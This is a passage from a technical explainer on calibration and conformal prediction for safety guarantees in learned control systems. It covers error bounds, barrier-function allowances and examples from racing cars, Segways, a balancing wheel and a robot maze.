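where bin j contains nⱼ of the n forecasts, fⱼ is the fraction of them with a safe outcome and pⱼ is their average. Suppose that 600 forecasts average 90% and 80% of those cases are safe, while another 400 average 60% and 65% are safe. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

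A low ECE does not make forecasts useful. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of safety every day, in a place where 70% of days are safe, has an ECE of zero, but their forecasts do not distinguish safe days from unsafe ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), penalises this. It is 0.21 for the constant forecast and zero for forecasts that always give the actual outcome a probability of 100%.

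### Predicting safety from images

Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, ask how likely a simulated racing car is to stay on the track for the next five seconds, given an image from its camera. The car's controller works directly from pixels, so it has no position or speed from which to compute a barrier value. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, extend the work to eight network designs and three systems: the racing car, a simulated cart pole, and a small physical "donkey car" that has to stay in its lane.

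A network's raw output is a score between 0 and 1 that need not match any frequency. In the paper's racing-car example, scores above 50% were too high and those below it were too low. Mao and colleagues tried several corrections on held-out data. The best for the racing car was isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the fraction of safe cases observed among similar scores and never gives a higher score a lower forecast. The table gives results for a plain convolutional network. The table's last column shows how often the network labelled an unsafe case as safe when it had to answer yes or no.

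| System and frames ahead | ECE before | ECE after | Unsafe cases labelled safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing car, 60 | 0.072 | 0.008 | 27% |
| Racing car, 180 | 0.139 | 0.009 | 54% |
| Donkey car, 30 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 26% |
| Donkey car, 90 | 0.280 | 0.075 | 43% |

Across all networks, systems and horizons, calibration lowered the ECE in 71 of 72 comparisons. In the other, the ECE rose from 0.0026 to 0.0032. Some of the original error may come from the training data, which the researchers resampled so that half of the cases were unsafe. A network trained on such data will tend to overestimate the danger wherever unsafe cases are rarer.

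At 180 frames, the racing car's forecasts were within one percentage point of the observed frequencies on average, but the yes-or-no labels missed more than half of the unsafe cases. This can happen because a 60% chance of safety is labeled "safe", so even when the forecast is accurate, the label is wrong in 40% of such cases.

The cart-pole results are harder to trust. For the same network at 30 frames, the paper gives an ECE of 0.739 before calibration and a Brier score of 0.190. The Brier score cannot be less than the square of the ECE for the same forecasts, and 0.739² is about 0.55, so either at least one figure must be wrong or the two must refer to different data.

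Mao and colleagues also bounded the remaining calibration error. They divided a separate set of forecasts into bins of equal size and drew many random samples from each bin. For each sample they measured the gap between the average forecast and the safe fraction, then chose a bound intended to cover 95% of such gaps. The bounds averaged 9.2 percentage points for the racing car, 4.1 for the cart pole and 6.3 for the donkey car. On test data, the bounds contained 96.2%, 96.1% and 98.5% of the gaps, respectively.

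With an average bound, a 70% forecast for the racing car becomes a range of about 61% to 79%. This range describes the fraction of safe runs among those with similar forecasts, not a single run, which is either safe or unsafe. The theorem's guarantee covers only one more sample from the same recorded bin, because all the samples come from that bin. Drawing more of them adds no information about new runs. The evidence that the range holds for new runs is its coverage on the test data.

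### Split conformal prediction

The bounds on those gaps come from conformal prediction, which can also bound the errors of a sensor or a dynamics model directly. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The name refers to splitting the data, with one part for training the network and another for calibration. For a network that estimates distance, the procedure is:

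1. Take n situations that the network did not train on and for which the true distance is available.
2. Record the size of the network's error in each.
3. Sort the errors and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest, where α is the accepted probability of a miss and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q.
4. For each new estimate, state that the true distance is within q of it.

With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest error.

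The proof uses only the rank of the new error, which is still unknown, among the 99 recorded ones. If all 100 errors come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. This assumes no ties, but ties can only raise the coverage. The result does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network.

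The formula uses n + 1 because the new error takes a place in the ranking too. With ten recorded errors, the ninth smallest covers 90% of the recorded ones but only 9/11, or 82%, of new ones. The formula gives ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the bound is the largest recorded error, which covers 10/11, or 91%, of new ones. As Angelopoulos and Bates state, coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it is close to the target when n is large.

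#### The smallest useful sample

With only eight recorded errors, the rank would be ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, and there is no ninth error. The new error is the largest of the nine with probability 1/9, or 11%, so even the largest recorded error cannot guarantee 90% coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set the bound to infinity in such cases. A finite bound requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, which rearranges to

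n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Calibrating an error bound takes at least 9 recorded errors for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. A miss rate of one in a million would take 999,999, so most hardware tests can't record enough errors to calibrate a bound to the very low failure rates of safety engineering.

#### Choosing what to rank

The procedure works with any score calculated the same way for every case. For example, a designer can divide each error by the standard deviation that the network predicted for it. If the 90th smallest of 99 ratios is 4, an estimate with a predicted standard deviation of 0.2 m gets a bound of 0.8 m, and one with 0.5 m gets 2 m. This method suits an ensemble like the one Singh tested, where the disagreement between members ranked errors well but was far too small. Multiplying by a single factor corrects the scale on average, but not for each forecast horizon separately.

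When a car approaches a wall, distance readings that are too short are harmless, so the designer can rank the signed errors (reading minus true distance) and allow only for readings that are too long. If errors in both directions are equally common, the signed bound for 90% coverage is the same size as an ordinary bound for 80%.

A bad score makes the bound useless, but the bound is still valid. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that coverage holds even if the scores are random noise. The resulting sets are then random too, and just large enough to contain the truth at the required rate. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a method is good, so a fair comparison also reports the size of the bounds.

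### Exchangeable errors

The ranking argument assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable errors need not be independent.

If a range finder has a constant offset and fresh noise in each reading, its errors are not independent, because they share the offset, but every order of them is equally likely. The guarantee therefore holds if the 99 recorded errors and the new one all come from this sensor. It also holds if they come from 100 randomly chosen cars, one error from each. In that case, if the noise is small, about one car in ten has an offset beyond the bound, and almost all of that car's readings fall outside it. The guarantee does not hold if the 99 errors come from one car and the new one from another, because the 99 share an offset that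 the new one lacks.

Wear breaks exchangeability as well. If a sensor's error grows a little every day, the newest error is always the largest of the 100, and a bound with a nominal coverage of 90% fails every time. Fog or an unfamiliar road surface can have a similar effect. So can changing the controller, because the new one takes the system to different states.

Errors at successive steps of a single run are rarely exchangeable, because errors close together in time resemble each other more than distant ones do. At 500 readings a second, 99 consecutive readings cover about a fifth of a second, and the same patch of glare may affect all of them. Mao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each calibration example comes from a separate, independent run.

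### What the percentage refers to

A stated coverage of 90% does not make clear what it is 90% of. Papers on learned controllers use at least five versions.

| Promise | Meaning of 90% | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal coverage | A new error is within the bound with 90% probability, averaged over calibration sets and situations | Exchangeable errors |
| Coverage given the calibration data | The bound from this particular calibration set covers at least 90% of new errors | Independent errors from one distribution, and a small chance that the promise fails |
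| Coverage at each state | The bound covers 90% of errors in every state separately | Assumptions about how errors vary between states |
| Coverage of a whole trajectory | In 90% of runs, the error stays within the bound at every step | Exchangeable runs |
| Long-run average | Over a long enough run, 90% of errors are within their bounds | No assumption about the errors, but the true value must become known after each step |

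Split conformal prediction provides marginal coverage. It also covers whole trajectories if the designer ranks runs instead of single errors.

#### Coverage given the calibration data

Marginal coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, but a real system uses only one. If the 99 errors in that set happen to be unusually small, the bound will be too small for as long as the system uses it.

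Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, analyzes how much true coverage varies between calibration sets when the errors are independent. If the errors also have a continuous distribution, his result implies that the true coverage follows a beta distribution. With n = 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 85%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

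A designer can protect against an unlucky set by choosing a higher rank. Taking the 95th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 90th gives a true coverage of at least 90% with a confidence of 97%. Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder rule, which replaces α with

α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted probability of an unlucky set. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this rule needs at least 150 errors before it gives any usable value. With 1,000 errors, the designer has to aim for a marginal coverage of 93.9%. Lindemann and Deshmukh teach the same correction for control systems. Either way, two probabilities describe the result, one for the bound and one for the calibration set behind it.

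#### Coverage at each state

Marginal coverage also averages over situations. If 10% of a car's approaches to a wall are on wet roads, a bound with 90% coverage could hold on every dry approach and fail on every wet one. Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, warn that such failures can occur in parts of the state space that the calibration data underrepresent. They add that a robot cannot use a bound of the same size everywhere to choose between a route where its model is accurate and one where it is not.

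Ideally, coverage would be 90% at every distance, speed and road condition. Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate the result to say that if a method guarantees coverage at each state for every possible distribution, its bounds have infinite expected length at almost every state whose exact probability is zero. With continuous quantities such as distance and speed, that includes practically all states. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites the same limit for continuous features.

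A car almost never returns to exactly the same distance and speed, so the calibration data contain errors from states near its current one but none from that exact state. Unless we assume that nearby states have similar errors, the error in the current state could be any size, and only an infinite bound is sure to cover it.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, that coverage be 1 − α within every group of situations that makes up at least a fraction δ of the total. An ordinary conformal bound with a miss rate of αδ meets this requirement, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most a fraction α of it. Covering 95% of every group of 10% or more this way takes 99.5% overall coverage, which requires at least 199 recorded errors and makes the bounds much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

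Coverage within each group is achievable if the designer names the groups in advance. Vovk shows that ranking just the errors from the same category as the new case gives coverage within each category, assuming only exchangeability. A designer could, for instance, calibrate separately for wet and dry roads. Marques and Berenson use an algorithm to divide the robot's states and actions into regions, and calibrate each one separately. Each region needs at least 19 errors of its own for 95% coverage, so 50 regions need at least 950. The guarantee within a region is still only an average, so a small icy patch in the "wet" region could have no coverage at all.

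#### Coverage of a whole trajectory

A car can hit a wall if its error bound fails at a single step, even if the bound holds at every other step. If a bound holds with 95% probability at each step and the steps are independent, the probability that it holds at all of 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

If the error is instead a constant offset, the bound holds either at every step or at none, and the probability for the whole run stays at 95%. But every run could also have five misses, at steps that vary from run to run. The bound would still hold in 95% of runs at each step, but no run would be free of misses. Coverage of 95% at each step is therefore compatible with coverage of the whole run anywhere between 0% and 95%.

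A union bound removes this uncertainty without assuming independence, because the probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the miss probabilities at each step. To keep the total at 5% over 100 steps, the designer allows 0.05% at each step. The formula for the smallest sample requires 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 calibration errors for each step. The errors for a given step must come from different runs, so the designer needs 1,999 runs.

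Scoring whole runs takes far fewer. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, record the largest error of a dynamics model in each run,

s = max over t of ‖ε(t)‖,

where ε(t) is the model's error at time t. They then apply the conformal ranking to these values. If the largest error in a new run is within the bound, so are all its other errors. At 95% coverage this needs only 19 runs, whatever their length, because each run contributes a single number and the runs only have to be exchangeable with each other. The score also takes account of any dependence between steps. When errors within a run are similar, its largest error is not much bigger than a typical one, and the bound stays small.

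Nineteen runs are the minimum, though. The bound is then the largest error seen in any of them, and the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points. It falls below 85% in about one set in 22. The guarantee also applies only to runs as long as the recorded ones, since a longer run has more opportunities for a large error.

When errors grow with time, as they do when a model predicts further ahead, a single bound for the whole run can be too wide at the early steps because the late errors determine it. A designer can reduce this excess width by dividing the error at each step by its typical size at that step, estimated from separate data, before taking the maximum. The bound then widens over the run in proportion to the typical error.

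#### Long-run averages

A machine that wears out or moves to a new environment cannot rely on exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the bound during use instead. Their method keeps a working miss level αₜ, which determines how large a bound to take from the recorded errors, and updates it after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

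Here errₜ is 1 if the bound failed at step t and 0 if it held, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the bound, and each success raises αₜ by 0.001. Nine successes therefore offset one failure, so αₜ stays level when the bound fails at one step in ten.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Over T steps, their sum is γ times the difference between the expected number of misses, αT, and the actual number. The level αₜ can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. If it falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite and cannot fail, so the level rises again. If it exceeds one, no value satisfies the bound, which must fail, so the level falls. The sum of the changes is therefore limited, and dividing by γT gives

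|misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

This guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, even one an adversary chose. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, because coverage holds only on average over the data stream.

The average can take a long time to settle. If αₜ starts at 0.1, the right-hand side after 1,000 steps is 0.91/10 = 0.091. With a target of 10%, the guarantee therefore allows a miss rate between 0.9% and 19.1%, or up to 191 misses. A step size of 0.1 would narrow the margin to one percentage point either side of the target, but then two misses in a row could push αₜ from 0.1 to below zero and make the bound infinite. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which gives a margin of 18.1 points after 1,000 steps.

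Their results were better than this worst case. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a target coverage of 90% and measured the coverage over windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks. A method with a fixed miss level clearly failed to stay close for several, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

Calculating errₜ requires the true value at each step. A stock's volatility is known at the end of each day, but a car's computer does not have the true distance to the wall, and if it did, it would not need a bound on the sensor's error. The method is better suited to predictions that a later measurement can check, such as where another car will be in half a second, although any error in that measurement affects the update.

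The guarantee also doesn't restrict when the misses occur. Suppose a car drives for 900 steps in the open, where its sensor is almost perfect, and then for 100 steps beside an obstacle that makes the sensor unreliable. The bound holds at each of the first 900 steps, so αₜ climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the bound shrinks to almost nothing. The bound is then too small at all 100 steps beside the obstacle, which makes the miss rate over the whole run exactly 10%, as intended.

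The update accounts for neither the timing of misses nor their severity. A near miss and a catastrophic failure change αₜ by the same amount, which *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls "severity-blindness". The paper's version makes a larger correction when a miss coincides with the system leaving the safe set, but that correction only affects later steps.

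## From a calibrated error bound to a safe action

A calibrated bound describes the errors of a sensor, an actuator or a model. A designer wants to know something else, namely whether the car will hit the wall. Papers that get from one to the other rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The bound contains the error with probability 1 − α.
2. The allowance in the safety condition is large enough to absorb any error within the bound.
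3. Some available command always meets the tightened condition.
4. The errors have the same distribution when the new controller runs as they had during calibration.

If all four premises hold, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − α. As long as the error stays within the bound, a command that meets the tightened condition also meets the ordinary barrier condition, which keeps the system in the safe set. The error leaves the bound with probability at most α, and the system may stay safe even then. The probability of safety has the same scope as the probability in the first premise, so coverage of a single reading supports safety only until the next reading.

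### How large the allowance has to be

Dean and colleagues worked out the allowance for a sensor error that never exceeds a known size ε. The rate at which the barrier value h changes has a part that does not depend on the command, F(x), and a part that does, G(x)u. The barrier condition is then

F(x) + G(x)u + γh(x) ≥ 0,

where γh replaces the more general α(h), since α now stands for the miss rate. The filter only has the estimate x̂, so it has to evaluate all three terms in the wrong place. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change per unit of change in its input. If x̂ is within ε of the true state, F is wrong by at most ε times its Lipschitz constant L_F, and the same goes for γh and G with their constants L_h and L_G. The filter therefore requires

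F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + γh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_F + L_h + L_G‖u‖).

Any command that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the original one at the true state. The allowance grows with the size of the command because the command's effect depends on the true state, of which the filter has only an estimate.

For the braking car, F is −v, G is v/10 and γh is d − v²/20, with γ = 1. At speeds up to 20 m/s, the Lipschitz constants are L_F = 1, L_h = 2.24 and L_G = 0.1. When d = 25 m and v = 20 m/s, a car with perfect sensors has to brake at 7.5 m/s² or more. If ε = 1, with an error of one metre counted the same as an error of one metre per second, the minimum rises to 9.6 m/s².

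Much of that increase is unnecessary if only the distance reading can be wrong. A 1 m distance error changes h by 1 m and does not affect F or G, so 8 m/s² would be enough. The Lipschitz constants give a sufficient but larger allowance because they cover the worst error in every direction and for each term separately, much as interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as a new one.

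### When no command qualifies

An allowance that is too large can rule out every command. If ε were 1.5 instead of 1, the car would have to brake at 10.7 m/s², but its maximum is 10.

Dean and colleagues give a formula for the largest error that still leaves a permitted command. The error has to be smaller than at least one of two quantities:

‖G(x̂)‖/L_G or (F(x̂) + γh(x̂))/(L_F + L_h).

Below the first limit, a strong enough command outweighs the allowance it adds. The system is safe without any command below the second limit. For the car, the first limit is 20 if commands can be as large as necessary, but brakes that saturate at 10 m/s² reduce the largest tolerable error to about 1.2.

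The formula can also guide how training data is collected. Dean and colleagues use a simple model in which a learned sensor's error at a given state is a fixed part plus a part that shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples. If the fixed part is small, a state that tolerates half as much error needs four times as many examples. They therefore recommend collecting more data where the tolerable error is small, instead of sampling evenly. They have to halve the tolerable error to state the requirement in terms of true states, which are available during training.

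Engineers often add a slack variable to the filter, an amount by which a command may violate the condition at a heavy penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the proof does not apply at any step where the slack is above zero.

Dean and colleagues tested their robust filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled platform whose pitch angle and pitch rate must stay within limits. In one test, the pitch reading was off by a constant 0.2. An ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside. In a second test, a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated position and pitch. Again, only the robust filter kept the Segway safe from the same starting state.

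The largest estimation error in that robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 that the filter allowed for. The Lipschitz constants were unproven, because they were estimated from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can miss a steeper slope between them. The run still stayed safe, which is possible because the filter allows for error in the worst direction, and most errors are in other directions.

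### A calibrated bound at every state

The Segway filter needs a value for ε, which Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) obtain from data in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*. They lay a grid over the states in which the system operates and use a simulator to generate many noisy readings at each grid point. Conformal prediction gives an error bound for each point. The filter uses the largest of these bounds plus a term that covers the states between grid points. This term is the grid spacing multiplied by a factor that depends on the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the network.

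This gives coverage at each state, which no useful method can guarantee without assumptions. This method assumes that errors change only gradually from one state to the next. The Lipschitz constants cover part of that assumption, but the noise must also be similar at neighbouring states. If a patch of glare falls between two grid points, the bounds at those points don't account for it.

The controller takes a reading, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. The filter therefore has to allow for the system's motion between readings as well as the error in the state estimate. Yang and colleagues choose a total allowance Δ larger than the error bound. They set the time until the next reading to the difference between Δ and the error bound, divided by the system's maximum speed. During that time the true state stays within Δ of the estimate with probability 1 − α.

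The safety guarantee is therefore 1 − α for each interval between readings, and (1 − α)ᵐ for m intervals. In a test of the method, a simulated small racing car had to drive along a corridor 1.5 m wide and turn a corner. A laser scanner measured the distance to the walls along 64 rays, with random noise that made every distance too long. The accepted miss rate was 25%, the calibrated bound was 0.34 and Δ was 0.35.

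The car stayed safe in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds each, compared with 16 for a filter without an allowance. The bound also held during driving, with 75% of the errors below 0.32. But the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a whole run is practically zero. The car can move at up to 1.41 m/s, so a difference of 0.01 between Δ and the bound requires a new reading at least every 7 milliseconds. A 30-second run therefore has more than 4,000 intervals, and 0.75 to the power of 4,000 is about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

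Longer intervals would help only a little. Setting Δ to 0.7, almost half the width of the corridor, would still leave 118 intervals and a guaranteed probability of only about 2 in 10¹⁵. To guarantee a probability of 90% over the original number of intervals, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 40,000. Calibrating to that rate would take about 40,000 readings at every grid point, but the whole calibration set contained 12,500.

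The 93% is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not explain. The likely reason is that a single miss rarely matters. A new reading replaces a bad one after 7 milliseconds, in which time the car can travel 1 cm.

### A calibrated bound for a whole run

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, avoid this decay by calibrating on entire runs. They consider systems whose sensors measure only some of the state variables, such as a car that measures its position but not its speed. An estimator fills in the rest. Each calibration run's score is its largest estimation error, so with probability 1 − α the conformal bound q holds at every sampling time of a new run.

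Between sampling times the error can grow. Jahanshahi and Chen assume that its rate of growth is at most L times its present size plus a constant w. After τ seconds it is then at most

q e^{Lτ} + (w/L)(e^{Lτ} − 1).

For example, with q = 0.3 m, L = 1 per second and w = 0.5 m/s, the bound grows to 0.38 m over a tenth of a second. It returns to 0.3 m at the next sampling time.

They then replace the distance to failure at the estimated state with the smallest distance to failure at any state within the error bound. If the danger is an obstacle, this is the same as enlarging the obstacle by the error bound. Calculating this allowance does not require a Lipschitz constant for the safety function, so it avoids some of the waste in the car example.

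They compute a control barrier-value function from this tightened distance. This function is a Hamilton–Jacobi value with an extra factor that makes it satisfy a barrier condition. Its calculation includes the limits on the commands, so it addresses the third premise directly, whereas an ordinary barrier function is a designer's guess and may have no permitted command in some states. Where the barrier-value function is positive, some permitted command keeps the estimate safe against the worst disturbance in the model. The calculation treats the estimator as a system with its own dynamics, and the calibrated error determines how strongly that system can be disturbed.

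The result is a probabilistic guarantee for the true state over a fixed period, which Jahanshahi and Chen illustrate on an obstacle-avoidance problem. The guarantee requires valid values for L, w and three other constants, and the true states for all the calibration runs. Each added state variable greatly increases the computation needed for the value function, as in other grid-based Hamilton–Jacobi methods.

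A bound that covers a whole run also requires the calibration runs and the new run to come from the same closed loop. This is hard to arrange because the filter uses the bound q, which is not known until the calibration runs are over. The bound of Yang and colleagues holds at every state in the grid, so it stays valid if a new controller visits different states. However, it weakens with every reading, so a designer has to choose between it and the whole-run bound, which may fail once the controller changes.

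### Errors in the actuator

Suppose the actuator delivers u + d, where d is an error of size at most δ. The error changes dh/dt by G(x)d, so h can fall faster by up to ‖G(x)‖δ. A designer who knows δ can subtract that amount in the barrier condition, and the system stays in the safe set.

A designer who does not know δ can aim for a weaker property, input-to-state safety. The system may then leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on δ and shrinks to zero as δ does. One way to achieve this is to require

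F(x) + G(x)u + γh(x) ≥ k‖G(x)‖²

for some positive number k. The actuator error takes away at most ‖G‖δ and the new term adds k‖G‖², so the net loss is never more than δ²/(4k), whatever the value of ‖G‖. It follows that h cannot fall below −δ²/(4kγ).

Suppose a robot drives towards a line on the floor and its command is its velocity. Its distance from the line is h, with γ = 1 and k = 0.1. If the delivered velocity is wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, the robot can end up 10 cm past the line, compared with 20 cm without the extra term. However, the term also makes a robot with a perfect actuator stop 10 cm short. The designer can paint the line 10 cm in front of the real danger if 0.2 m/s is a realistic limit on the error. The robot must also be able to meet the condition past the line, by backing away. The braking car can't meet it once it has passed the last safe braking point.

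Input-to-state safety suits an actuator that delivers roughly what the controller commands. It does not suit one that sometimes delivers nothing.

### The balancing wheel

In *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation*, Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues (2026) study an actuator of that kind. They started with a commercial one-wheeled board, whose built-in controller keeps it upright and cannot be changed. A rider controls the board's speed by leaning and turns it by twisting. The researchers added a sliding weight to imitate leaning and a flywheel to imitate twisting.

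The flywheel can store only limited momentum, so it turns the board in 0.8-second pulses with a pause after each. Friction under the tyre determines whether a pulse turns the board. In 19 usable test pulses on wood treated with talc, none of the 12 weakest turned it, and four of the seven strongest did. From this, Harwani and colleagues estimated that a full-strength pulse turns the board with probability 0.54, but the 90% credible interval runs from 0.24 to 0.84.

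The stopping distance is also uncertain. At 0.35 m/s, a simple model in which the weight acts directly as a braking force predicts 0.13 m. A model that includes the weight's slow movement and the built-in controller's response predicts 0.53 m, or 0.63 m with the least favourable parameters.

Their supervisor chooses between sending a pulse, driving and braking. It keeps driving only while the path that the board would take if it braked now stays inside the safe set. This is another way to ensure that a safe action exists, because braking was still safe at the previous check. The robust version of the supervisor plans with the longest stopping distance. It also updates its estimate of the friction after every pulse, and it stops for good if pulses seem to have less than a 10% chance of working. To allow for a board that drifts sideways as it brakes, it widens the zone around a person by 10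 cm plus

2Dσ√(D/3),

where D is the stopping distance and σ describes how fast the heading wanders. With σ = 15° per square root of a metre and D = 0.63 m, this term is 15 cm.

The simulations compared three designs over 500 runs each. The nominal design ignores friction and uses the simple braking model. The learned design uses the average of the fitted models, and the robust design adds the precautions.

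| Outcome | Nominal | Learned | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed safely | 1.8% | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| Entered a forbidden area | 20.4% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Ran out of time | 77.8% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Stopped deliberately | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

The nominal design completed few runs, mainly because 91% of its pulses were too weak to turn the board. Harwani and colleagues present it as a measure of how much ignoring friction reduces performance, not as a serious competitor. Comparing the learned and robust designs is more informative. Most of the robust design's improvement over the learned one came from planning with the longest stopping distance. Adding only this change to the learned design gave 91.4% safe completions and 2.2% violations. With higher friction, the robust supervisor stopped deliberately in 94.6% of runs and caused no violations.

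The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Each time the board brakes, the sideways drift at any given point of the path has at most a 4.6% probability of exceeding its allowance. Harwani and colleagues add up these probabilities over a run, so the bound is 23% for five braking events and reaches 100% at 22, where it is no longer informative. The bound also applies to each point separately, not to the whole path, and it assumes that the heading wanders at random. The five test drives used to set σ contradict that assumption, because the heading changed in the direction of the commanded torque in all of them.

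All the runs in the table used simulated boards drawn from the same fitted models that the supervisor used. Harwani and colleagues also tested boards that differed from those models. With parameters outside the expected range, the robust design's violation rate rose to between 6.0% and 12.3%, compared with 20.7% to 37.0% for the learned design. In the worst case, moving the weight changed the board's acceleration instead of its speed, and both designs entered a forbidden area in at least 99% of runs. Allowing for uncertain parameters does not help if the form of the model is wrong. The form used for the board's response to the weight is an assumption that no braking test has confirmed.

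### How an allowance can cause the errors it should absorb

The remaining assumption is that the error distribution stays the same when the new controller runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show with a small example that a designer cannot assume this. In their example, the sensors are perfect, and the error is in the model that predicts how the system responds to commands.

The system has one state variable x, and it is safe while x ≥ 0. Its model and its true behaviour are

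model: dx/dt = u; truth: dx/dt = −(1 + x)u.

The model gets the direction of every command wrong. Its error has size (2 + x)|u|, so larger commands cause larger errors.

The designer collects calibration data with a policy that always commands −0.3, running it for two seconds at a time from random starting points between 0 and 1. Since commands work in reverse, x rises and every run is safe. The largest error in a run is between 0.85 and 1.39, depending on the starting point. The designer sets the allowance to 1.34 because the error stays below that in 90% of runs.

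With γ = 0.5, the tightened barrier condition is u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The filter takes the command closest to −0.3 that satisfies it, which is 1.34 − 0.5x for every x between 0 and 1. This command is positive, which in the model pushes the system away from danger but in reality pushes it towards danger, and every run leaves the safe set within about 0.63 seconds. The error is at least 2.5 from the start, nearly twice the allowance, so the bound holds in none of the new runs, although it held in 90% of the calibration runs.

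The first three premises hold here, because the bound was correctly calibrated for the old policy, the allowance absorbs any error up to 1.34, and a permitted command always exists. A larger allowance would make matters worse, because at x = 0 the command equals the allowance and the error is twice the command. The error therefore exceeds any positive allowance. A filter with no allowance would have kept this system safe, because its commands are never positive while x ≥ 0.

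A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, and one test with a positive command would reveal the mistake. But any such design has the circular dependence that led to the failure. The allowance determines the controller, the controller determines which states and commands occur, and these determine the errors from which the designer calculated the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues build on an earlier method by Hsu and Tsukamoto. That method is valid if the calibration runs come from a policy that already meets the condition with the final allowance, but nobody can run that policy before knowing the allowance.

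### Limiting the effect of each update

Their repair changes the controller in small steps and recalibrates after each one. It relies on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which other researchers developed for inputs that an attacker has altered. Here the designer's own update takes the place of the attack. Suppose q covers the old errors with probability 1 − α, and the update can raise any error by at most M. An error that was below q is then below q + M after the update, so q + M covers the new errors with at least the same probability.

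Each round, or episode, has three steps:

1. Run the current controller, which has allowance r, from many random starting points. Record the largest model error in each run and calculate the conformal bound q.
2. Find the smallest new allowance r′ for which r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.
3. Build the next controller with r′.

κ limits how much the largest error in a run can rise per unit of change in the allowance. If r = 2.0, q = 2.2 and κ = 0.3, the new allowance is (2.2 − 0.3 × 2.0)/(1 − 0.3), or 2.29. The extra 0.09 above q covers the rise in error that the update may cause. If κ is 1 or more and q exceeds r, no new allowance is large enough, because raising the allowance may raise the error by at least as much. In the example with the reversed commands, κ is at least 2.

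The guarantee has two probabilities, like other guarantees that are conditional on the calibration data. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the next controller is safe in at least a fraction 1 − α of runs. The guarantee covers one update at a time. If a designer wants it to hold for all of 19 updates, each with δ = 5%, the risks add up to 95%, which leaves a confidence of only 5%. The first controller does not have to be safe, so collecting the first data set may involve real failures.

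To calculate κ, the designer needs to know Lipschitz constants for the true system, the model and the controller, as well as a region that no run will leave. The true system is unknown, so its constants have to come from physical knowledge or an estimate. Two runs that start together but follow slightly different controllers can move apart exponentially, so the value the formula gives for κ also grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this value can be conservative for long runs, and suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead.

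The experiments compared four ways of choosing the allowance. In one test, a simulated robot drove through a maze of 17 round obstacles, and near each obstacle its true motion was rotated by up to 32° from the commanded direction. The test had 20 episodes, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 further runs to check the controllers. The target coverage was 90%. The table shows results from the last episode.

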